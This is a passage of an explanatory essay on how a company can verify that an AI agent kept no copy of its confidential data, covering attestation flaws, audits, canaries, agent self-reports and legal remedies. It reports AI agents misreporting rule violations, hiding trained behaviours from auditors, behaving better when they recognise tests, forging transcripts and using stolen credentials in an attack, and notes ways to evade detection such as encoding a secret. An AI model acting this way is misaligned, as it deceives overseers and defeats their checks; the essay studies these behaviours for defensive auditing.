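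Some attacks don't require opening the server. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how host software can read an AMD enclave's memory or forge its reports. *SKYFALL* recovers data that an enclave has left in the processor's cache. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the secret from which AMD's Milan processors derive their signing keys. Asad and colleagues report that the first flaw used in that attack has since been patched. But an attacker who already has a chip's secret can sign reports for any version of its firmware, so the wholesaler cannot exclude that chip by requiring the latest version.

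### Proving where the machine is

Since hardware makers do not plan to stop physical attacks, researchers have turned to proving who has access to the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that an ordinary attestation report does not show where a server is. An operator can therefore claim that the agent is in a guarded data centre while running it on a server at home.

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who found that an attacker can also divert a connection from the server a user has checked to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp.

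Sakurai proposes that a cloud company sign a certificate for the identification number of every chip in its data centres. The wholesaler would compare this number with the one in the attestation evidence, which takes about five milliseconds. If an operator had stolen the signing key from a server at home, the check would still fail, because the maker's certificate ties that key to the home server's chip, which is not on the cloud company's list. Sakurai argues that the proposal also makes diversion harmless, provided that every server on the list is physically secure. Intel offers a similar system for its own processors.

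The certificate should come from a company that has nothing to gain from the customer list, because an operator that owns its servers could certify them and then attack them. If the agent runs in a large cloud company's data centre, the agent's operator can't touch the server, but the cloud company's maintenance staff can, and they could install De Meulemeester and colleagues' device in minutes.

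## What an audit can and cannot show

Attestation can help only with the wholesaler's next agent, but the wholesaler can still pay someone to search for what the last agent kept. This audit uses logs, scans, interviews with the agent and planted canaries, which are fake records or credentials that raise an alarm when someone uses them.

| Method | What it can find | What finding nothing means |
|---|---|---|
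| Logs | The agent making, sending or deleting a copy | No copy went through a channel that somebody recorded |
| Scans of disks and accounts | A copy that still exists | No recognisable copy was in those places on that day |
| Interviews | A copy the agent admits to or lets slip | Very little, unless agents with copies usually confess |
| Canaries | Someone using a copy | Nobody has used a marked part of it yet |

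If the auditor finds the customer list on one of the operator's disks, the operator still has a copy. A clean result is less conclusive, because the auditor may have missed a copy.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that 10% of agents like the wholesaler's keep a copy, and that an audit would find it 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 such agents, 100 keep a copy. The audit catches 60 of them and misses 40. The 900 honest agents also pass, assuming no false alarms, so 40 of the 940 agents that pass have a copy. That is about 4.3%. If p is the chance of a copy before the audit and d is the detection rate, the chance after a clean result is

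p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

The suspicion that remains after an audit depends heavily on the starting figure. A wholesaler that began at 50% would still be at 29% after the same clean audit.

The detection rate is hard to know and varies with how the agent came to hide things. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, in which another model wrote many varied texts for the model being tested to continue. The same tool reached 86.6% on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It hardly helped with models that had learned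 from example conversations and then had the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing.

These rates may be too optimistic for the wholesaler, because flattery shows up in ordinary conversation, but an agent can talk for hours without a reason to mention a password. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) also found that results varied widely. Supplying the first words of a model's reply drew out two kinds of hidden knowledge very reliably, but no method worked well when auditors asked models directly about a secret word.

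An agent that knows how the audit works can lower the detection rate. If it gets the rate down to 10%, a clean result still leaves a 9.1% chance that a copy exists, almost the same as before the audit.

To avoid a trap, the agent may only need to recognise that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result, from a quick experiment in one environment, very tentative. But if a trap caught 34% of unsuspecting agents with copies and 7% of those that recognised it, an agent that passed would still have a 6.8% chance of holding a copy if it was unsuspecting and a 9.4% chance if it recognised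 the trap.

Auditors could correct for a model's awareness of being tested if they knew how much it changes behaviour. In Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts were scored as showing that this awareness had shaped a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

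Repeating the audit helps only if the audits miss different things. Three independent audits, each with a 60% detection rate, would all miss a copy 6.4% of the time (0.4³), and three clean results would leave a 0.7% chance. Now suppose that 30% of kept copies are in outside mailboxes that none of the auditors knows about. Each audit finds six-sevenths of the other copies, so its overall detection rate is still 60%. All three miss a copy with probability

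0.3 + 0.7 × (1/7)³ ≈ 0.302,

which leaves a 3.2% chance. A hundred more audits of the same kind would barely reduce it.

### Why a scan needs a history

Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, show how a scan at the end of a job can mislead. They gave agents a data-processing task in a folder containing a planted Python file with the same name as a standard software component. If the agent's program loaded this file instead of the real component, the file left a marker on the disk and the task continued normally. This happened in 62 of 90 trials. In 10 of the 62, the agent later deleted or overwrote the marker, so a scan at the end would not have found it intact.

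Checking the marker alone also produced a false alarm, because one agent avoided the trap but saved its own report where the marker would have appeared.

Yang and colleagues could tell these cases apart because a monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every time a file appeared, changed, moved or disappeared. Similarly, if the wholesaler's auditor finds no customer list in the working folder, the auditor can tell whether the agent never put one there or moved it elsewhere on the last day only by checking a record that the agent could not edit.

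### The July transcripts as evidence

The METR and Redwood Research investigation of the July attack shows how much an auditor can learn from logs when the company cooperates. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They were unpaid but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They interviewed nine researchers and could request data, but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had affected some judgement calls in drafting.

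The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a search can miss agents whose behaviour doesn't match the expected signs. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. In total they reviewed about 1,300.

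They then estimated how much was missing by picking 100 messages from the board at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Most transcripts had small gaps, so the collection captured a little over 90% of what agents did on the board.

Checking one record against another is a good way to estimate a detection rate, but it covers only activity that reached the board. The investigators believe agents sent only a small minority of their communication by other routes.

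A record this complete is enough to reconstruct an attack, but not to show that no password leaked. Even if the investigators had traced all 100 sampled messages to agents in the collection, as many as 3% of the board's messages could plausibly have come from agents outside it, because a sample of 100 would miss all of those about 5% of the time (0.97^100). The board had about 63,000 messages, not counting files, so 3% is about 1,900, any of which could contain a password.

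Agents may also have altered the evidence. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages on the board and saw none succeed. But by the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran it. The investigators also found small, obvious forgeries in about 7% of the transcripts and could not rule out subtler ones.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol read them. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked what they could by hand but had to rely on the agents for much of the rest.

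GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the transcripts, had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the reading agents may have shared the attackers' blind spots. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description. The agent that read this transcript did not make clear that the description was deceptive. When the investigators asked another reading agent to review the case, it said the first reader may have made the behaviour sound too concerning. A second review by the same model is therefore a poor substitute for an independent audit.

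Logs also don't help if people misjudge them. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network scanning. According to OpenAI, responders traced it to a test in which agents were exchanging messages through the package store, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

### Canaries detect use

Before its next job, the wholesaler can add 20 invented customers to its list of 5,000, each with an e-mail address used nowhere else. If a message arrives at one of these addresses, someone has used the list. The wholesaler can also leave a fake database password in a settings file and set the database to raise an alarm when anyone tries it.

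*PHANTOM* (2026) credits Spitzner with formalising the idea and distinguishing four kinds of canary: fake accounts, files, database records and credentials. Juels and Rivest later proposed storing decoy passwords beside each user's real one, all in scrambled form. A thief who unscrambles them cannot tell which is real, and the server raises an alarm if someone logs in with a decoy.

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a simple formula for fake credentials. If an agent can see m real credentials and k fakes and picks one at random, and the alarm fails a fraction β of the time, then

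chance of detection = k/(m + k) × (1 − β).

With one real password, three fakes and an alarm that fails 10% of the time, an agent that picks a password at random has a 67.5% chance of setting off the alarm. That chance drops to zero if the agent can tell which password is real. The wholesaler's agent logged in with the real one throughout the job, so it has no reason to try the others. Chauhan and Revankar's prototype supplies the real credentials to the agent's tools, much as a credential broker does, and nothing in the text the model reads identifies a credential as genuine. The fakes also imitate the character patterns of real credentials, because an unusual length or prefix could reveal that they are fake.

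A filter that searches the agent's messages for the fake password can miss it if the agent encodes it or sends it one character at a time. An alarm in the database still works, because anyone who tries the password has to enter it in its original form.

Neither kind of alarm detects a copy that nobody uses. Suppose a competitor gets the wholesaler's list and e-mails 500 of the customers, chosen at random. There is about an 88% chance that at least one of them is invented. If the competitor e-mails 100, the chance is about 33%. If it only studies the prices, or if the list sits in an outside file until the agent fetches it next month, the chance is zero. A year without an alarm is some evidence that nobody stole the list to use right away, but it is not evidence against a thief who is willing to wait two years.

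When an alarm goes off, it may not show who kept the list. The wholesaler's agent sent customer records to the data-cleaning service as part of its job, so the invented customers could have leaked from that service.

### The agent's own report

A confession is useful because the wholesaler can check it. If the agent says it saved the list in a webmail draft, the auditor can look there, and a false confession wastes only a little time. But the confession may be incomplete, because the agent might leave out a copy or have no record of one it made before its context was cleared.

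An agent's denial that it kept a copy reduces suspicion more when an agent with a copy would be more likely to admit it. If agents with a copy deny having one 95% of the time, a denial lowers a 10% suspicion to 9.5%, compared with 0.6% if they deny it only 5% of the time. The wholesaler needs to know how honest its agent is, but measurements of models' honesty vary greatly.

In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) gave agents tasks in which one fact, such as a line in a policy, determined whether an action was allowed. After reading that fact, four models broke the rule in 2% to 13% of runs. The reports that followed were false 5%, 7%, 46% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. The other reports included both confessions and reports that left the action out, which the researchers counted separately.

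Some agents acted first and then asked for permission as if they had not yet acted. When refused, they reported that they had been unable to go ahead. Across 1,081 violations, reports were false 70% of the time after such a request and 8% of the time otherwise. An auditor with reliable logs can look for these late requests. Showing these agents a true log of their actions before they wrote the report reduced false reports only from 80% to 71%.

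More often, an agent leaves the problem out of its report. In Yang and colleagues' trials, 49 of the 62 final reports written after the planted file had run did not mention the security problem. Three reports denied that the file had run, including one from a trial in which independent logs showed it running 19 times. These reports do not prove that the agents meant to deceive anyone, so *MCAIR* (2026) treats a report that claims too much as a mismatch with the log, without assuming intent.

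Newer models seem more honest on some tests, but the improvement has not been steady. Digital Applied (2026), relaying Anthropic's figures, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries of unsuccessful coding sessions 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5. But Anthropic found the later Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and peralice found Fable 5.2 describing its solutions with numbers that differed from those in its code.

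The wholesaler could instead ask the agent how likely it would be to keep a copy. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well 12 models could predict their own behaviour on nine sets of tests. Predictions based on a description of the situation barely correlated with what the models did (0.04, where 1 would be perfect). The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but asking them about AI agents in general gave 0.28. The models also predicted less harmful behaviour from themselves than from AI agents in general. An agent's opinion of its own trustworthiness is therefore a poor basis for the 10% starting figure.

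Even a sincere agent can be wrong about what it holds. The assistants whose memory screens listed nothing are an example. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 repeatedly asked people to check its statements about itself against evidence of its internal states. If an agent denies holding something, the wholesaler should likewise check the denial against logs and scans.

### Reasons to audit anyway

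An audit can deter cheating even if it often misses copies. Suppose an operator would gain $20,000 by keeping the customer list and lose $50,000 if caught. With a 60% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $30,000, which is more than the operator would gain. With a 10% chance, it is $5,000, which is too little to make cheating unprofitable. This works on an operator with money to lose. An agent may not care about money, but peralice's experiment suggests that telling some agents about a test can change their behaviour too. However, announcing a test can also make it less informative, because an agent may behave well only when it expects to be tested.

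Logs can also show the most the agent could have kept. If the wholesaler's database log shows that the agent opened only 500 of the 5,000 customer records, the agent cannot have copied the other 4,500 from that database. This holds even if the agent lies or has hidden storage nobody has found, as long as the database logs every read and the agent cannot change the log.

The wholesaler can use the same log to identify which secrets to rotate. It should normally change every password the agent saw, even after a clean audit. Suppose misuse of a password would cost $50,000 and there is still a 4.3% chance that the agent kept it. If the agent would misuse the password if it had it, the expected loss is about $2,100, while changing the password may take an employee an afternoon.

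The wholesaler cannot replace the 500 customer records to make old copies useless, as it could with a password. It has to accept the chance that a copy exists that the audit did not find, or find someone who will pay if the records turn up elsewhere.

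## Legal duties to return or destroy, and certificates of destruction

If the 500 customer records turn up elsewhere, the wholesaler will want the agent's operator to pay, and the operator will usually pay only if a contract or a law requires it to. Courts and regulators have long dealt with people and companies that hold information they cannot give back. They rely on penalizing those who keep a copy, use it or lie about it, and rarely try to prove that no copy survives.

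### The duty to return or destroy

When the work ends, a typical confidentiality agreement requires the recipient to return or destroy the documents, any copies, and often any notes based on them. One of the recipient's officers may have to confirm this in writing.

The duty to return or destroy usually has two exceptions. The recipient may leave automatic backups alone until the system overwrites them, because picking one client's files out of a backup is expensive. It may also keep whatever a law, regulator or lawsuit requires it to preserve, which lawyers call a legal hold. The duty of secrecy normally still covers anything it keeps. Some agreements add a residuals clause, which lets staff keep using ideas they remember without consulting the material.

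A residuals clause does limited harm when the staff are human, because people forget. A consultant who spent a week with the customer list might remember ten large customers and a few prices. An agent with stored memory can keep all 500 records word for word, and its operator could argue that the agent merely remembers them. The wholesaler's contract should treat the agent's memory files, summaries and search indexes as documents, and limit the residuals clause to people. It should also require the operator to repeat the deletion after restoring any backup.

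For personal data in the European Union, the duty comes from the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). In the GDPR's terms, the wholesaler here is the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the agent's operator is the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Article 28(3)(g) requires their contract to say that when the service ends, the processor "deletes or returns all the personal data", whichever the controller chooses, and deletes existing copies.

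That clause, reproduced in full in Convert's *Article 28 GDPR Processor*, exempts only data that EU or national law requires the processor to store. It does not mention backups or memory. The next clause requires the processor to give the controller the information needed to demonstrate compliance, and to allow audits and inspections. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/915* (2021) supplies standard wording for such contracts, which requires a processor that deletes the data to certify that it has done so.

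These duties cover only personal data, such as the florist's home address and the names of people who place orders. The wholesaler has to rely on its contract and on trade secret law for the matching method and the prices it charges a hotel chain.

### What a certificate records

Companies that dispose of old computers often follow NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), the current revision of SP 800-88. NIST defines sanitization as making access to data on a storage medium "infeasible for a given level of effort". The 2014 edition (Kissel, Regenscheid and colleagues) included a sample certificate with spaces for the device's maker, model and serial number, the method and tool used, how someone checked the result, and the signature of whoever did the work.

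The current edition still calls for a record of each storage medium, according to the data-erasure company Blancco. It also distinguishes more clearly between verification, which confirms that the wiping operation finished, and validation, which confirms that the data can no longer be accessed.

If the operator shreds a drive and gives the wholesaler a certificate with the drive's serial number, the wholesaler has good evidence that nobody will read that drive again. The certificate does not cover a second drive that nobody listed, or a webmail draft. A claim that the operator has destroyed every copy is much broader, and certificates for individual drives support it only if the list of drives is complete. An operator that rents storage from a cloud company may not know which drives held the data.

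### Three years of assurances about Facebook data

The Cambridge Analytica case shows how inaccurate such a broad claim can be. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, collected Facebook data through a personality quiz. About 270,000 people in the United States took the quiz, but Facebook at the time also let apps collect data about users' friends, so Kogan obtained data on tens of millions of people. He computed personality scores and sold the scores and data for about 30 million Americans to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy in the SCL group.

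The Guardian reported the arrangement on 11 December 2015. Facebook contacted Kogan and Cambridge Analytica the same day, according to the *Complaint* (2019) in which the SEC, the US securities regulator, accused Facebook of misleading investors. Facebook told both to delete the scores, and told Kogan to delete everything his app had collected. The ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018) says the demand to Cambridge Analytica covered all the data and anything derived from it. Cambridge Analytica told Facebook that it had deleted what it received.

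In June 2016 Kogan signed a certification that he had deleted the data. He also admitted in it that he had given Cambridge Analytica names, birthdays, locations and page likes, although both had told Facebook the previous December that he had passed on only scores. On or around 3 April 2017, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, certified on behalf of SCL that the data was gone "from both active and redundant storage".

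The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, searched the company's offices under a warrant in March 2018. Employees confirmed they had made some effort to delete the data, but said models built from it might remain. The ICO concluded that the company had failed to delete all the data in good time despite its assurances.

According to a later letter to Parliament from the ICO (2020), staff ran keyword searches on the servers in early 2016 to find and delete Kogan's data. Around the time Nix signed the certificate, they used scripts to delete more of it from linked databases and backups, including a database called "kogan_import". The company had therefore still held some of the data more than a year after it first told Facebook the data was gone. As outside scrutiny increased, its own staff were unsure how well the deletion had worked. An honest mistake is therefore at least possible, and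 the ICO does not accuse Nix in the letter of knowingly signing a false statement.

Even with a true certificate from SCL, other copies would have remained. The ICO found data in personal Gmail accounts and on servers. It also found evidence that Kogan's company had shared data with another firm and two universities. In the US Federal Trade Commission's 2019 ruling, *Opinion of the Commission*, Phillips found that other people or companies still had the data or models based on it. The FTC accepted the alleged facts because Cambridge Analytica, which was bankrupt, never answered the complaint.

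The ICO had far better access than the wholesaler will ever have. It reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data, but could not always tell whether what it found came from Kogan's app. It finally required those it had contacted to certify that they had deleted their data.

Facebook also had a hint that Cambridge Analytica was still using the scores. The SEC alleged that from August to November 2016, some Facebook employees knew Cambridge Analytica was naming its advertising audiences after personality traits. The names gave Facebook a reason to check whether the company had kept Kogan's scores, but did not prove that it had, because it could have worked out the traits from other data.

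### What a signature adds

Asking for a signature had some effect. Kogan corrected his account when he had to certify it, and SCL's staff deleted more data around the time Nix signed. The certificates were useful mainly because they made someone answerable for a false statement. They did not show that all the data had been deleted.

The FTC's *Final Order* against Cambridge Analytica, issued in November 2019, required the company to delete the data and any "algorithms or equations" derived from it, then confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The company also had to name everyone with whom it had shared the data. It could keep data for as long as a government agency or a court required. The order also permanently banned the company from using, selling or benefiting from the data, so it could not legally use any copy that survived the deletion.

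Liability deters only someone who has something to lose. Cambridge Analytica had filed for bankruptcy in May 2018. The ICO said it would otherwise have imposed a substantial fine, but decided that the money would only have come from the company's creditors. Facebook, which had accepted the certificates, was still solvent and paid the ICO £500,000 without admitting liability. In an announcement reposted by PogoWasRight, the ICO criticized Facebook for, among other things, not doing enough to ensure that the remaining holders deleted the data.

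The wholesaler should expect the same difficulty with a small operator. In the earlier example, a 60% chance of losing $50,000 outweighed the $20,000 an operator could gain from keeping the list. If the operator has only $10,000 to lose, its expected loss is $6,000, so keeping the list becomes profitable. The wholesaler could ask for insurance or hold back part of the fee until the list is out of date.

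### Knowledge in a person's head

A court can order an employee not to disclose or use a formula, but it cannot order him to forget the formula, because he could not obey and nobody could check. Disclosure and use are actions that often involve other people, so they may leave evidence.

Courts have sometimes issued such orders before anyone has done anything wrong. FisherBroyles (2026), a law firm, describes how B. F. Goodrich sued Wohlgemuth, a technical manager who had left for a direct competitor. There was no evidence that Wohlgemuth had disclosed anything, but the appeals court approved an injunction, reasoning that a court may act to prevent a future wrong.

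The court in *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995) went further and kept a manager out of his new job. According to the judgment, available in the database of the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, William Redmond ran PepsiCo's business in California and knew its prices and marketing plans for 1995. In November 1994 he accepted a job at Quaker, which made the rival drink Gatorade. PepsiCo argued that he could not help relying on what he knew when he made decisions for Quaker. It did not claim that he had taken any documents.

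The appeals court agreed that a company can win by showing that a former employee's new job "will inevitably lead him to rely on" its trade secrets, which lawyers call the inevitable-disclosure doctrine. The trial judge had found that Redmond lied to PepsiCo about his plans, and that the "only practical verification" of his good behaviour would be his own word. When the wholesaler's agent says it has kept nothing, the wholesaler likewise has no practical way to verify this beyond the agent's word.

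The trial judge barred Redmond from the job at Quaker through May 1995 and from ever disclosing PepsiCo's secrets. The job ban kept him away from Quaker's decisions while much of what he knew about PepsiCo's plans for that year was still useful. The appeals court said his objections would have been stronger if the job ban had been permanent.

Critics object that the doctrine punishes people for what they know. Redmond had signed a confidentiality agreement but had not promised not to work for competitors, as the law firm Seyfarth's *Inevitable Disclosure Still Not Settled* (2005) points out, so the court in effect gave PepsiCo a promise he had never made. The judges acknowledged that trade secret law should not stop people earning a living. They also accepted earlier rulings that neither taking a similar job at a competitor nor an employer's fear of misuse is enough. The decision therefore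 depended heavily on Redmond's dishonesty, though the judges admitted that his behaviour might have an innocent explanation.

Epstein Becker Green's *Posts tagged PepsiCo Inc. v. Redmond* reports that the doctrine has had less influence than lawyers expected in 1995. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also prevents federal courts from using that law to restrict someone's employment merely because of what the person knows.

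The objection about earning a living is much weaker for an agent. If a contract bars the wholesaler's agent from working for competitors for a year, the operator bears the cost and can include it in its price. An agent can also keep one employer's information out of its work for another, which the trial judge doubted Redmond could do. The operator can give the competitor a new agent with an empty context and no access to the old memory, as long as nobody has trained the model on the wholesaler's records.

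But Redmond changed jobs once, and PepsiCo knew about it, whereas an operator can serve the wholesaler and its competitor in the same hour without telling either. The wholesaler would have to look for signs that its information was being used, such as an e-mail to one of its invented customers or a competitor that repeatedly undercuts its private prices by a few cents.

### Orders to delete a model

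A ban on use is hard to apply to a model trained on wrongly obtained data, because every answer may draw on that data a little. The FTC has sometimes ordered companies to delete the whole model instead. In 2021 it required Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, along with models and algorithms built from users' uploads. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that a model is a product of its training data, so deleting only the photos would have let Everalbum keep part of what it had gained from them.

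The blog Pixel Envy asked how a company could remove some users' photos from a model that served everyone without reverting to an earlier version. Deleting the model avoids that problem but destroys what the model learned from properly obtained data. The FTC relies largely on the company's statement that it has deleted every copy.

The FTC used the remedy again in December 2023, when it ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete facial-recognition images and algorithms built from them. The agency may now be abandoning the remedy. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference in March that people see deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures".

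In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic for downloading their books from pirate libraries. In a 2025 settlement, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and to destroy the files it had downloaded from two of these libraries, along with copies made from them, unless it had a legal duty to preserve them. It did not have to delete or retrain any model. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The settlement left authors free to sue over what the models produce.

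The wholesaler needs to decide which kind of deletion it wants before it signs a contract. If the contract mentions only files, the operator could destroy the customer list and keep an adapter trained on it. Wording like the Cambridge Analytica order's would cover the adapter, because it extends to any work product that originated "in whole or in part" from the data.

### Who would sign for an agent

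An agent could write and digitally sign "I have destroyed all copies", but a court cannot fine or imprison it for perjury. The statement would be no better as evidence than the agent's other reports about itself. A person has to sign on behalf of a company that can pay, but several companies may each know part of what happened.

| Who signs | What the signer can check | What the signer may not know about |
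|---|---|---|
| The agent's operator | Its own disks, logs and memory systems | Drafts and accounts the agent created elsewhere |
| The company that runs the language model | Stored requests, and whether it trained on them | Files the agent's tools copied on other machines |
| The cloud company | The storage it rented to the operator | Where the agent sent the files |
| The data-cleaning service | The records it received and passed on | Every other copy |

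All four could sign true statements about their own systems while the customer list was still in a webmail draft. The operator is best placed to make a broader promise because it chose the agent's tools and can limit where the agent sends data.

A certificate signed in good faith can still be false. If an OpenAI officer had certified on 24 July 2026 that nobody was running the models behind the Hugging Face attack, the certificate would have been false because of the overlooked checkpoint.

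An operator's liability for a copy it doesn't know about depends on what it promised. A signer commits perjury only if they know the statement is false or at least don't believe it, and many certificates are true only "to the best of my knowledge". An operator that signs such a certificate has little reason to look for unknown copies, since finding one would only create work. The wholesaler can instead ask the operator to promise to pay if a copy traceable to the job turns up, whether or not the operator knew of it.

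Suppose the operator thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent left a copy somewhere it has not checked. A further search would cost $2,000 and find such a copy 60% of the time. If the operator must pay $50,000 when a copy turns up, and every copy eventually does, the search saves it an expected

0.1 × 0.6 × $50,000 = $3,000,

so the search is worth the cost. If only half of such copies ever turn up, the saving falls to $1,500 and the operator will not search. Under a promise that covers only known copies, the search saves it nothing.

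The wholesaler could raise the payment to offset the low chance that a copy will surface, although courts in some countries refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment. The wholesaler would also have to show that the copy came from this job and not from the data-cleaning service or its own staff. Putting different invented customers in the list given to each company would help show where a copy came from.

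The operator's promises don't bind a stranger who has already downloaded the list from a public site. The wholesaler may be able to sue that person if it can find them. Otherwise it can collect the $50,000, but the stranger will still have its customers' names.
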